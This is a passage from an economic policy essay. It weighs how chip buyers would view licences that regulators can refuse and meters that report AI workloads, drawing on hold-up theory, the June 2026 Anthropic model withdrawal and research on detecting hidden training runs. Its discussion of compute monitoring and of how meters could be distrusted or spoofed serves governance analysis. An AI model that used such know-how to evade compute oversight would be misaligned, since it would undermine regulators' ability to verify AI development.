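The terms of the licence may also change. Under Petrie's design, applicants could have to state who owns the chips, where they are and what they will be used for, and another firmware update could add finer controls on use. If governments could not compel owners of existing chips to install the licensing firmware, Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export decisions. After the update, the chip would block a return to the old firmware.

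A buyer could lose its licence without having done anything wrong. Petrie notes that regulators could hold back licences more broadly if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in an advanced AI model. A hospital's chips could then stop because of a model that the hospital had never used. Remote shutdown is also prominent in Chinese warnings about American chips.

Economists call this problem *hold-up*. The classic account is a 1978 paper by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, while the next-best publisher would pay only $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can demand a discount of almost $2,000 a day, and the printer will still earn more by accepting than by switching publishers.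 A printer who expects this may not install the press at all.

The same thing can happen with a chip. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts four years, earns $2 an hour and costs $0.50 an hour to run. Spread over four years, the purchase price comes to about $0.86 an hour. Before buying, the operator would agree to a licence fee of at most

$2.00 − $0.50 − $0.86 = $0.64 an hour

After buying the chip, the buyer would pay up to $1.50 an hour for a licence, because the $30,000 is already spent and an unlicensed chip earns nothing. Reselling the chip would not help much if the next owner also needed a licence. The issuer can therefore charge an extra $0.86 an hour by waiting until after the sale.

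A regulator probably wouldn't ask for money before renewing a licence, but it could ask for customer lists or detailed usage reports. An operator that would never have bought a chip with an intrusive meter might later accept such a meter to keep its licences. Some of the aversion to licensing is therefore aversion to metering, or to whatever else the issuer might demand.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed the theory further in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), which defines ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. By this definition, the buyer of a licensed chip owns only part of it, since the issuer keeps the right to decide whether the chip runs in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

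The prospect of future business usually restrains hold-up. A chipmaker that abused its licences would lose customers, but a regulator does not depend on chip sales. Petrie argues that chipmakers should not make the licensing decisions because they have a conflict of interest, such as wanting to avoid bad publicity from refusals. That conflict of interest gives buyers some protection.

### Putting a price on the risk

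Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips that each earn $2 an hour. If its licences lapse for 30 days, it loses

10,000 × $2 × 24 × 30 = $14.4 million

in revenue, ignoring any savings on electricity. If there is a 1% chance of such a lapse each year, the expected cost is $144,000 a year. Suppose also that the chips have $200 million of value left in them, and there is a 0.5% chance each year that the issuer refuses to renew their licences ever again. This adds $1 million a year.

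The total is about $114 per chip per year, less than 0.4% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Permanent refusal accounts for nearly nine-tenths of it, though it is only half as likely as a temporary lapse. But the probabilities are invented, because nobody has run such a scheme. If the chance of permanent refusal were 5% instead of 0.5%, that risk alone would cost $1,000 per chip per year. Two reasonable buyers' estimates could easily differ this much, especially if they have different views of the American government.

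Buyers may also demand a discount larger than the average loss, partly because the chips would all stop at once. If 1% of an operator's 10,000 chips break down each year, it loses about 100 and can keep spares to replace them. A 1% yearly chance of losing all the licences has the same average loss, but spares won't help if they need licences from the same issuer.

A lapse is worse for a cloud company that borrowed to buy its chips, because it still has to make its loan payments while the chips are idle. If a 30-day lapse pushed the company into a default that cost its owners $100 million, a 1% annual chance of a lapse would cost them an average of $1 million a year, about seven times the estimate based on revenue alone. A large company with plenty of cash could absorb the loss from the same lapse.

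People also tend to dislike odds they can't estimate, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in a 1961 paper. An operator can look up failure rates for power supplies, but has no comparable record for licence refusals. Refusals would be most likely during a political crisis, when replacement chips might be hardest to get.

Finally, the calculation includes only the times when the chips stop. In a hold-up, the weaker party usually gives in before that happens, so an operator could go ten years without a lapse and still have made concessions to avoid one.

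### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

No owner of an AI chip has yet lost a licence of this kind. The closest recent event involved AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

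The government worried that a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The interruption lasted 19 days for most users. Losing its licences for that long would cost the operator in the example above about $9.1 million.

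The order makes the fear of losing access more credible because it shows that the US government will withdraw a commercial product from foreign customers overnight, without accusing them of anything. It probably also used a legal tool familiar in the chip trade. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the order was most likely an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, and notes that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government has not published the order, so this is an inference. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reaches the same conclusion, and adds that such letters are not new but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

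The aftermath also looks somewhat like hold-up. When Anthropic announced that the controls were gone, it promised the government expanded early access to some future models, dedicated research teams and a significant amount of computing power for testing. It's hard to say how much of this was a concession, since the company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. The order was meant to deal with one company's models, but it may have affected other companies too. Two weeks after it, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that Anthropic's example had made such requests hard to refuse. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration.

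Adam Conner (2026), writing in October for the legal website Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions*, says that the administration has still not released its framework for advanced models, so it is unclear which models the framework covers. A chip buyer would have a similar problem if a regulator did not publish its rules, and could only guess at the chance of refusal.

But Anthropic's customers had never bought a copy of its models, which ran on servers the company controlled, whereas the operator of a Malaysian data centre owns its chips and has physical possession of them. BIS can send a letter to stop the next shipment, but it cannot switch off an ordinary chip that has already arrived. Offline licensing would remove this protection and make a chip the buyer owns more like a service the buyer rents. Buyers can therefore learn little from the episode about the risk of owning ungoverned American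 chips, and more about what the government might do if it had licences to withhold.

A licence scheme could also be more precise. Americans lost access to the models because Anthropic couldn't sort its users, but a chip licence applies to a particular chip, so the issuer could refuse to renew one owner's licences, or only those for diverted chips, and renew the rest.

It is also unclear how much the order reflects Washington's attitude to its allies. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis argues that it may have been a justified or a disproportionate response to a cybersecurity problem, but should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. This is a fair point about motives, but a foreign operator loses the same revenue whether or not its supplier's government meant to hurt it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)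 summed up the message to customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI", and CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, stressed that there was no warning or transition period.

None of these commentaries measured what customers did next. If many customers had switched to non-American models and stayed with them after 1 July, that would be better evidence of aversion than any statement.

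### Two commercial comparisons

Businesses already use some chips under licences that can lapse. Nvidia sells software that divides a GPU into virtual GPUs so that several virtual machines can share it. Each virtual machine must borrow a licence from a licence server that the customer installs.

According to Nvidia's documentation for version 16 of the software, a machine without a licence starts at full capability, but after 20 minutes its graphics slow to 15 frames a second and its computing performance falls. After 24 hours, its graphics slow to 3 frames a second, and programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, stop working. The restrictions end as soon as the machine gets a licence, according to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*.

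Ordinary faults can leave a paying customer without a licence. Nvidia (2025) warns that if virtual machines shut down improperly, the server may hold their licences for seven days and run out of licences for other machines, though customers can shorten this period. Nvidia's list of known issues, updated in November 2026, includes licensing failures after a driver upgrade or when using a proxy server, and a request that times out. A government scheme would need to expect similar problems, which suggest that accidental lapses would be more common than deliberate refusals.

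Nvidia still sells this software, so some businesses evidently tolerate a renewable licence. But Nvidia earns money by granting licences and has no reason to refuse a customer who pays. The customer also runs the server and has 24 hours to fix a fault before computing stops. A regulator's licence would have none of these advantages unless someone designed them in, so Nvidia's sales are little evidence that buyers would trust a government with the same mechanism.

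The other product is Intel On Demand, which charged customers to unlock features in some Xeon server processors. Intel appears to have abandoned it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, the project's public code repository closed to changes in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature, and suggests that its unpopularity is the likely reason. According to TechRadar, an earlier Intel scheme that charged owners of a cheap Pentium processor to unlock more of it also met a hostile reception and ended quickly.

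The main complaint seems to have been about price, so this does not prove that buyers reject licences on hardware. Customers disliked paying again for circuits already in the chip they had bought. Intel offered features through either a one-time activation or metered use, and a one-time activation has no regular renewal that an issuer could refuse. TechRadar does mention that smaller businesses were unsure about their long-term costs, which is closer to the fear of changing terms. Still, nobody outside Intel knows how much this worry mattered compared with the price or a lack of interest in the features.

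### What would make the risk tolerable?

It is fairly easy to protect buyers from accidental lapses, but protecting them from deliberate refusal would require the regulator to give up much more, because the scheme exists to make refusal possible.

If every chip holds a spare licence for 30 days, the 30-day lapse in the example costs the operator nothing. If the regulator refuses renewal permanently, the reserve protects at most another $14.4 million of revenue, or about 7% of the $200 million at stake. But the regulator must also wait an extra 30 days before it can stop a smuggled chip or respond to an emergency. Petrie wants chips to store several licences to avoid needless interruptions, but he also lists stockpiling among the possible attacks. To counter it, he proposes making owners prove that they have used their old licences before they receive more. The regulator would still have to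 decide how many spare licences an owner can reasonably hold before it counts as stockpiling.

Longer licences have a similar effect. If licences last a year and the regulator decides at some random point in the term not to renew one, the owner will have six months left on average. That is enough time to look for other chips or go to court, but a smuggler would get the same six months and could train a large model in that time. A power cut ends the current licence in both of Petrie's designs, however long the licence is, but only the firmware version lets the owner restart with a spare.

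An operator could also stagger its renewals. If licences last 30 days and a thirtieth of them expire each day, a 30-day interruption idles the average chip for about 15 days, and the loss falls from $14.4 million to $7.2 million. The regulator gives up only the ability to stop the whole fleet on the same day.

Reducing a chip's speed helps only if the reduction is moderate. A chip running at 1% of its performance, as in the RAND version, would earn about two cents an hour, so the operator would still lose nearly all of the $14.4 million, though it might be able to save its work. At half speed the loss would be around $7.2 million, assuming customers pay in proportion to performance. But a smuggler could then make up for the missing licences by stealing twice as many chips.

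Spreading the decision among several issuers is the most promising protection against an arbitrary refusal, but the details matter a great deal. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two out of three, mainly so that a thief who steals one key can't issue licences. For the buyer, these two rules have opposite effects. Suppose there are three issuers, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing an honest buyer at any given renewal:

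| Signatures required | Chance that an honest buyer is refused | Who can stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| All three | About 3% | Any one issuer |
| Any two | About 0.03% | Any two issuers together |
| Any one | 0.0001% | Only all three together |

Compared with relying on a single issuer, requiring all three signatures triples the buyer's risk of wrongful refusal, while requiring any two of the three cuts that risk by a factor of more than 30. If one signature is enough, wrongful refusals almost disappear, but a smuggler only has to persuade or deceive the most lenient issuer.

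These figures depend on the issuers being independent. Three offices of the US government would probably all refuse for the same reason at the same time, so a Malaysian operator would gain little from having all three. It would gain more if one issuer were in Malaysia and another in a neutral country, but then the US government could no longer stop a chip unless at least one other government agreed. Petrie's 2025 paper leaves open whether the issuers would be national regulators or parties to an international agreement.

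The hold-up literature also suggests a contractual remedy, in which the issuer promises to compensate the operator for any licence refused without good cause. A large enough bond, held by a third party, could cover the operator's lost revenue and reassure its lenders. Fully covering the operator in the example against permanent refusal would require a $200 million bond, and the two sides would still need a court they both trusted to decide what counts as good cause.

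## What does a workload meter reveal?

An operator whose licences lapse can go back to work once the issuer renews them, but a company whose training method leaks through a meter cannot make its rivals forget it. How much could leak depends on what the meter records. O'Gara and colleagues sort meters by purpose: counting operations, telling AI training from other work, and checking properties of a model or its data. A buyer would care more about how detailed the resulting record is, which gives four levels:

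| Level | What the meter records | What an observer could infer | Who would value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | Operations over a month, a year or the chip's life | The scale of the work and, if the number of chips is known, how busy they are | Regulators, lenders, competing cloud companies |
| Activity over time | Power, memory use or network traffic at short intervals | Whether the chips are training a model or running one, and when that changes | Regulators, rivals guessing at release dates, engineers looking for faults |
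| Detailed hardware counters | Memory reads, instructions and similar figures for each small program the chip runs | The approximate size and shape of a model | Rival developers, customers checking that they got the model they paid for |
| Evidence about the program or model | Fingerprints of model weights, test results, in some designs the data itself | Training data, techniques and capabilities | Treaty inspectors, safety regulators, anyone who wants to copy the model |

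The boundaries are loose, since a meter that reports its total every second is already recording activity over time.

### A total count

Take a cluster of 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the peak speed of an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of that peak over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The meters would report a total of

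1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations

A regulator could compare this with a legal threshold. According to Ansari, the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This cluster would need about 290 days to perform that many operations.

The total shows how large a training run could have been, but not what method it used. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one), and running it takes two. The cluster could therefore have trained a model with 10 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 70 billion parameters on about 2.5 trillion. Or it might have trained nothing and spent the month processing about 7 trillion tokens for customers of the larger model.

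A lender or a competitor would instead use the total to work out how busy the cluster is. Anyone who knows that it has 1,000 chips can divide the total by the most they could have done that month, about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and get 40%. If a cloud company's percentage fell to 25% the next month, they might suspect that it had lost a large tenant. Annual reporting would make such changes harder to see.

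The total is also hard to apply to the AI Act's threshold, because the threshold applies to a model and a meter counts the work a chip has done. Someone would still have to report which chips were used for which model. A regulator that doubted those reports would want a more detailed meter.

### A record of activity over time

Several research groups have recently tested how much an observer can learn about a workload without seeing its code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Its 1,404 runs on nine GPU models covered training, inference (running a trained model) and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier distinguished training from the other work with 98.2% accuracy, and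 did almost as well with 5 seconds of readings as with 30.

Rahman and Tajdari call these readings privacy-preserving because they contain no code, training data or model weights. A buyer might disagree, because even the fact that a company is training a model can be secret. If a rival learned that a developer's largest cluster had switched from training to inference, it could guess that a new product was close. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects much of the same data to monitor chip health, so whoever holds that data could probably draw similar conclusions.

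An observer with physical access can tell what kind of work a chip is doing without the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. Training stands out mainly because the chip regularly pauses its heaviest arithmetic to update the model's parameters. The result comes from a single GPU, so it may not carry over to other hardware. However, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier usually stayed above 90% accuracy when they fitted it to one type of data-centre GPU and tested it on another, which is encouraging for regulators.

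An inspector can also check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 while it was idle or running inference, and fitted a model to those recordings alone. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was doing undeclared training. In principle, this check requires less disclosure, because the inspector only needs to know whether the current matches the declaration. But the operator has to declare its work and let someone record examples of it. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor gave a false alarm for nearly all the time the chip was idle. An operator that often took on new kinds of work would presumably need frequent visits from the inspector.

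False alarms could also make a meter a serious nuisance to an honest operator with a large fleet, even if the meter is right more than 99% of the time. With complete recordings, Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day from a data centre with 10,000 chips. One alarm on one chip is a tiny sample, though, and inspectors could ignore alarms that came from only a few chips at a time, since a large training run involves many.

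Power draw is better evidence of the type of work a machine is doing than of the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power draw alone gives only a weak bound on how many operations a machine has performed. A regulator that wanted to know both the type and the amount would need a count of operations as well as a power record, and the buyer would have to accept both measurements.

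Network traffic can reveal more about a developer's training methods. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for diagnosing slow training jobs on a large cloud platform. The system uses only records of which machines exchanged data, when, for how long and how much, without looking at the contents. From one minute of these records, the researchers correctly identified every training job and how each developer had divided its model and data among the chips. They also reconstructed the timing of the training steps with an error below 0.3%.

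Jiang and colleagues report that tenants typically do not share their job configurations or performance data with the cloud company because of privacy concerns, even though sharing would help it find faults. This is about the closest thing to behavioural evidence of aversion to detailed metering, since these customers give up some technical help to avoid disclosure. But it is a general remark by the platform's engineers, who give no figures for how many tenants refuse or how much help they lose. The paper also shows that the cloud company got the information even though tenants did not share it.

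### Detailed hardware counters

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, and its most detailed counters record what each one does, such as how many bytes it reads from memory. These figures depend on the model's dimensions. sept-usc's *Wave*, the published code for a 2026 paper, uses them to check claims about a language model's size on three types of GPU. It tests whether the counters can expose a claim that is wrong by 25%.

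In one of its scenarios, a cloud company runs a model for customers. A customer who had paid for a large model might like proof that the company had not substituted a smaller one, and so could want this meter even if the chip's owner did not.

Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, using 24 counters. They also report that collecting the counters added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, because the software that reads them is a debugging tool. A one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. No operator could tolerate that continuously, whatever it thought about privacy, so a regulator would have to sample occasionally or wait for faster tools.

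GPU counters can leak information about the programs running on a GPU. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that one program on a shared GPU could work out internal details of a neural network that another program was running, such as the number of neurons in a particular layer (UC Riverside, 2018). Nvidia told the researchers that it would let system administrators stop ordinary programs from reading the counters.

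The researchers suggested limiting how often programs could take readings or how detailed those readings were. A governance meter could use the same limits, but they would have to be much stricter to hide whether a company is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari took only one reading a second, which is very slow for a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations in that time.

Counters are much less likely to expose the weights, the learned numbers that make a model valuable. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, hardware traces have leaked the architecture of models, but no method can recover the weights of very large ones reliably and at scale. This may change, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite research from 2026 that recovered some neural networks' weights from physical measurements. For now, a developer has more reason to worry that a detailed meter will reveal its design choices than its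 weights.

### Designs meant to disclose less

At the fourth level, a regulator wants to know something about the program or model itself. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* is the origin of much of the later work on doing this without handing over the model. As Ansari describes it, the scheme works like this:

1. During training, the chip's firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the model's weights.
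2. It computes a hash of each snapshot, a short fingerprint that would change if the weights changed but does not reveal them. It stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. Inspectors later choose a sample of chips and examine their logs.
4. The developer shows how its declared training run would have produced those logs. The checking takes place on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

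Very little information leaves the developer's premises between inspections, but for an inspection the developer has to bring a record of its training to the neutral cluster. A developer that expected one inspection in ten years would probably mind this much less than one that expected an inspection every month, even with an identical meter. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement without revealing anything else, but judged them too inefficient at this scale.

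O'Gara and colleagues describe a simpler version for reporting how much computing a company has done. Each chip signs its measurement with a private key, as it would sign a reply in a location check. Ideally, the chip would take the measurement in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects its contents even from the machine's owner. The signature only prevents forgery. Details of the company's work stay private because the chip signs and sends a single total and keeps the detailed log inside.

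The same isolated environment could attest to more specific claims, for example that a developer had avoided a prohibited dataset or carried out a safety test.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and both are inside an enclosure that wipes their secrets if anyone tampers with it. The guarantee processor can read all the instructions and data that pass in and out. It combines this information with reports from other chips and releases only a general statement, for example that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations to train a model.

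In the example of the 1,000 chips, the operator could prove that it had performed fewer than 10²⁵ operations without revealing that the real total was about a tenth of that. But each further yes-or-no question from the regulator could halve the range of possible totals, so ten well-chosen questions would narrow it to a range about 10²² operations wide, or 1% of the actual total. A buyer would therefore need a limit on the number of questions as well as a promise that each answer would be vague.

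FlexHEG also brings back some of the risk of offline licensing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the AI chip without one. They leave open who would control the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of governments. A company that chose this design to protect its trade secrets might therefore end up depending on someone else's updates.

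Another way to protect buyers is to hide which of them a measurement came from. *Penrose* (2025) proposes a way to collect performance data from many GPUs without any third party learning which applications a particular user runs, and simulates it for 100,000 GPUs. This could suit a government that wanted statistics on the whole industry, but a regulator checking whether one company had broken a rule would need to know whose chips it was measuring.

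The less intrusive designs are also further from being ready. In his April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates cloud billing records and workload classification with the operator's cooperation as currently deployable, citing 95% accuracy for classification across ten model architectures. He rates tamper-resistant on-chip metering, trusted execution environments for governance, Shavit's scheme and FlexHEG as requiring research and development. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips. Ansari cites a longer estimate from FlexHEG's designers, who thought strong physical security could take several years.

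A regulator in a hurry would therefore have to start with the kinds of metering with the weakest built-in privacy protections. These might be the first metering systems buyers encounter, and a bad experience could make them suspicious of better ones later.

### Would a buyer believe the meter?

Nobody has sold a governance meter yet, so any answer about buyers is an inference. A careful buyer would probably want more than the manufacturer's assurance that a meter protects privacy. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026), GPU firmware is closed-source and runs only if the vendor has signed it, so the owner can neither read the measuring program nor replace it with a trusted one. A signed report proves that the chip sent it, but not that the chip sent nothing else.

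Encryption can make this worse. It keeps outsiders from reading the report on its way to the regulator, but if the buyer cannot read it either, the buyer does not know what the regulator is getting. A better arrangement would let the buyer see the figures before the chip signs and encrypts them.

Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG to be fully open-source and open to audit. Publishing the design would help, but it would not prove that the chip in a particular data centre matches it. Petrie and colleagues accept that everyone involved would also need to be satisfied that the supply chain is secure. A Malaysian cloud company could do little to inspect a factory in Taiwan, so it would have to rely on an auditor.

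*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design meant to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. Devices on a data centre's cables would compute hashes of everything that goes in or out. An auditor could later demand the original data behind a hash, and that data would go to a separate facility for checking. The buyer would no longer have to trust a hidden program in each chip, but it would have to keep its data available and trust the facility.

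A buyer could also protect itself by limiting how much data the meter can send. A total of 10²⁴ operations fits in 10 bytes, and a signed report might need 100. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. At one 100-byte report a month, even a meter designed to steal them would need more than 100 million years to send them. The buyer could check that the limit held without understanding the firmware, as long as it controlled every connection out of the building. However, even a single bit can reveal a business secret, such as whether a company is training a model.

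The buyer must also trust whoever receives the data. O'Gara and colleagues warn that data shared with a government agency may become easier to steal, and that an agency holding so much sensitive information would attract attackers. If it collected reports from every leading developer, it would be a more valuable target than any one of them. O'Gara and colleagues are particularly concerned about military and government users, for whom even a rough idea of their AI capabilities may be secret.

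### Metering that customers already accept

Cloud customers routinely accept metering. A customer that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days expects a bill for 720,000 chip-hours and would worry if the provider had not counted them.

The customer understands what the bill is for and can check it against its own records. If the provider misuses the information, the customer can complain, sue or move to a competitor. The bill is also coarse, since chip-hours show only how long the customer rented the chips, not how heavily it used them. But a provider can learn far more than it needs for billing, as Jiang and colleagues found with network traffic, so customers also rely on the provider's contracts and reputation.

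IBM's mainframe customers provide a closer comparison, because they report on machines in their own buildings. Customers who choose sub-capacity pricing pay for some software according to their peak usage instead of the machine's full capacity. Each month they run an IBM tool on their own usage records and send IBM the report. The reporting can save them money, and they can read the report before sending it. IBM needs only the usage figures that determine the charge.

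A governance meter could copy much of this arrangement by reporting once a month in a short, readable format and giving the buyer a copy first. The financial incentive is harder to copy. A mainframe customer that uses half of its machine gets a smaller bill, but a chip owner that reports its usage to a regulator gets nothing unless the government offers something in return, such as faster export approval. A buyer can also leave a cloud company more easily than a regulator. The acceptance of commercial metering therefore suggests that buyers would put up little resistance to a monthly total if it came with a clear benefit. It is weak evidence that they would accept the same meter without one, and almost no evidence about whether they would accept detailed counters.

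### Why fleet size matters

An outage costs more when more chips stop, but a company can lose a trade secret through a single meter. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million if its training method leaked, and it thinks a detailed meter adds a 1% chance of this each year. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. With 1,000 chips, that is $500 per chip per year, or $2,000 over four years, nearly 7% of the price of a $30,000 chip. With 100,000 chips, it is only $5 per chip per year.

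These numbers are invented, and a company with 100,000 chips probably has more valuable secrets. If its method were worth $5 billion, the cost per chip would again be $500 a year. But the calculation suggests that a small developer with one very good idea might demand a larger discount per chip than a much larger one. It also suggests that a meter reporting only a monthly total would remove most of this difference, because it could hardly expose the idea.

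## What can be learned from China's warnings against Nvidia's H20 chip?

The most prominent objection to location tracking and remote shutdown so far came from the Chinese government. In the summer of 2025, officials questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip, which nobody has shown to have either feature, and then urged Chinese companies not to use it. The companies that would have used the H20 had little say in this, so the episode is weaker evidence that buyers reject governed chips than it may seem.

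### How the H20 came under suspicion

Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to fit within American export limits. 德正 (2025), writing for German broadcaster DW's Chinese service, puts its performance at 15% to 30% of the H100's, yet it brought in 80% of Nvidia's revenue in China. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) cites a Reuters report from that month that Chinese demand was so strong that Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC instead of relying on its stock.

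On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips and devices might contain back doors that manufacturers could use to switch on cameras and microphones or collect data. It suggested that people in key confidential positions use Chinese chips. A bill before the US Congress would have required location checks on exported chips, and the White House had just proposed exploring such checks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, these American plans were the main reason China then summoned Nvidia.

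On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors in the H20 and submit supporting material. The regulator said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technologies for "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" were mature, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator did not name the experts or describe a particular flaw.

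A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely fine for a company at no more than 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. In 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in less than two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. Other Chinese companies became very cautious about dealing with Micron, although the decision did not apply to them.

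Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. A few days later, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia did not object to optional monitoring software that customers install knowingly. It went beyond that position when it later decided to require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds abroad.

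Concern about the H20 continued after the denial. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the chip. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Ten days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still answering questions about back doors, though he insisted that demand from his Chinese customers was very large.

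### What Chinese companies bought in 2026

The dispute soon moved to a better chip, the H200. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, and in January BIS began considering licences case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). By May, the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

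These firms also needed their own government's permission. In July, Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to apply, stating how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

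*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 17 November it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in its third quarter, but left further sales out of its forecast. These figures are hard to reconcile because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the stockpile as sales that quarter, or the estimate of the stockpile is too high.

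Meanwhile, Chinese companies rushed to order a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allowed. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The companies probably ordered more than they need. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, which gives buyers a reason to inflate their orders. Even so, a year of official warnings had evidently not deterred these companies from ordering Nvidia products.

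### Location or shutdown?

The Cyberspace Administration complained about tracking and remote shutdown together, and ten days earlier the Ministry of State Security had raised secret data collection. These complaints roughly match the risks of the three features. Location verification could disclose a chip's site, offline licensing could cut off access, and workload metering could expose the work. We can't tell from a reaction to all three at once how much each contributed. If a buyer demanded $3,000 off an H20, the whole amount might be for the risk of shutdown, or $1,000 might be for each of the three risks.

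The statement's wording does not show whether the regulator objected more to tracking or to shutdown. The American proposals that prompted the statement were about location, but the regulator also mentioned shutdown. It may have considered tracking alone too mild to justify a summons, or it may have been repeating everything that the American experts had discussed. Separating the two objections would require a chip with only one of the features, and officials have never had to respond to one.

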